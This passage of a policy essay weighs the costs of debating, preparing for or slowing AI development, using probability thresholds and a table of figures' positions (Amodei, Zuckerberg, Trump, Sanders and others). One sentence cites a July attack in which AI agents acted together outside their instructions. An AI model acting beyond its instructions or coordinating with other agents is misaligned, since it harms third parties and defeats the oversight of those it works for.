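| 20 times | A quarter | 20% |
| 20 times | A twentieth | 100% |
| 5 times | All | 20% |
| 5 times | A quarter | 80% |
| 100 times | A quarter | 4% |

False alarms raise the threshold further. Suppose that a debate about effects that never come also reduces trust, and that this loss is three times as large as the cost of the debate itself. The threshold then rises from 5% to about 17% under the assumptions in the first row, and from 20% to 50% under those in the second.

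These figures show that people disagree about whether a public debate is worthwhile because they disagree about how much it would achieve. Two people can both put the chance of large effects at 20%, and one will think the debate obviously worthwhile while the other thinks it a waste. Arguing about AI timelines won't settle this disagreement.

The LEAP survey's medians imply roughly a 20% chance that most of its experts will agree by 2039 that AGI exists (an 80% chance that it happens this century, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it does). This is well above the 5% threshold, and about equal to the 20% threshold that applies if debate prevents only a quarter of the cost. The chance of large effects of some kind must be higher, since AI could do great damage or displace many workers without being AGI.

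This calculation is easy to abuse. Anyone who claims that being unprepared would be a million times worse than holding the debate can justify a debate about almost anything. Claims of very large harm therefore need evidence, and so does the claim that debate would reduce the harm. The July attack provides some evidence, because agents acted together outside their instructions and public reports of the attack led companies to change their safeguards. It does not show how much damage a stronger swarm would do.

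### Debating, preparing and slowing

People can want a debate about the pace of AI without wanting to slow it down. Preparation is a third option, which includes better cyber defences, incident reporting and help for displaced workers. The same arithmetic applies to each option, with different costs. Suppose preparation costs 2 units and would prevent half of a 20-unit loss, while a slowdown costs 8 units and would prevent three-quarters of it. Preparation is then worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 20%, and a slowdown only if it is above 53%. At 30%, it would make sense to debate and prepare without slowing down.

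This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They oppose drastic restrictions on AI development but want governments to make society more resilient and to gather better evidence about AI's risks. A legal scholar adds in a Jotwell review that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Trump's case against a slowdown is mainly about China. "We're leading China in AI," he said in September, and "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. But at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He is also willing to restrict parts of the industry. Business Standard's *Trump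 warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* notes that his government had just limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown and says each company has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators and wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving users instead of racing to make AI improve itself. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, similarly argued that safety is a matter for engineers more than lawmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI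 Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The letter's signatories think companies can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. Each would do best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing alone. Racing is therefore the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow.

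Zuckerberg in effect argues that a company does not lose so much by slowing down alone, because customers reward companies they trust. The Muse delay is some evidence for this, but Meta was not leading the field, and a company already behind has less to lose by waiting. Customers are also unlikely to reward a company for avoiding harm to strangers enough to make up for what it loses by slowing down. His argument therefore applies better to ordinary product safety than to attacks on third parties.

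Others want to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The legislators behind three state AI safety laws, including New York's, wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would require audits and limit how far AI can be left to improve itself.

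| | Debate the pace | Prepare | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's signatories | Yes | Yes, by developing tools for pacing | Only if it becomes necessary |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no full stop |
| Sanders | Yes | Yes | Pause, and ban superintelligence |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes, through a new agency | Signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes, through resilience | No |
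| LeCun | Takes part, but thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown | Sees human-level AI as too far off to make safe yet | No |
| Zuckerberg | Takes part | Yes, led by companies | Each company for itself |
| Trump | Calls the gravest warnings a hoax | Yes, under existing powers | No |

Nearly everyone in the table supports some form of preparation, so a debate focused on whether to pause may miss the measures with the widest support. The participants also differ over whether they object to any slowdown or only to a unilateral one. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

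The same question would help with Trump and Johnson. If their only objection is losing to China, a joint slowdown that both countries could verify would answer it. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November, Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). China may not be willing to slow down either. Its state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposals as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Amodei does want to deny China advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety.
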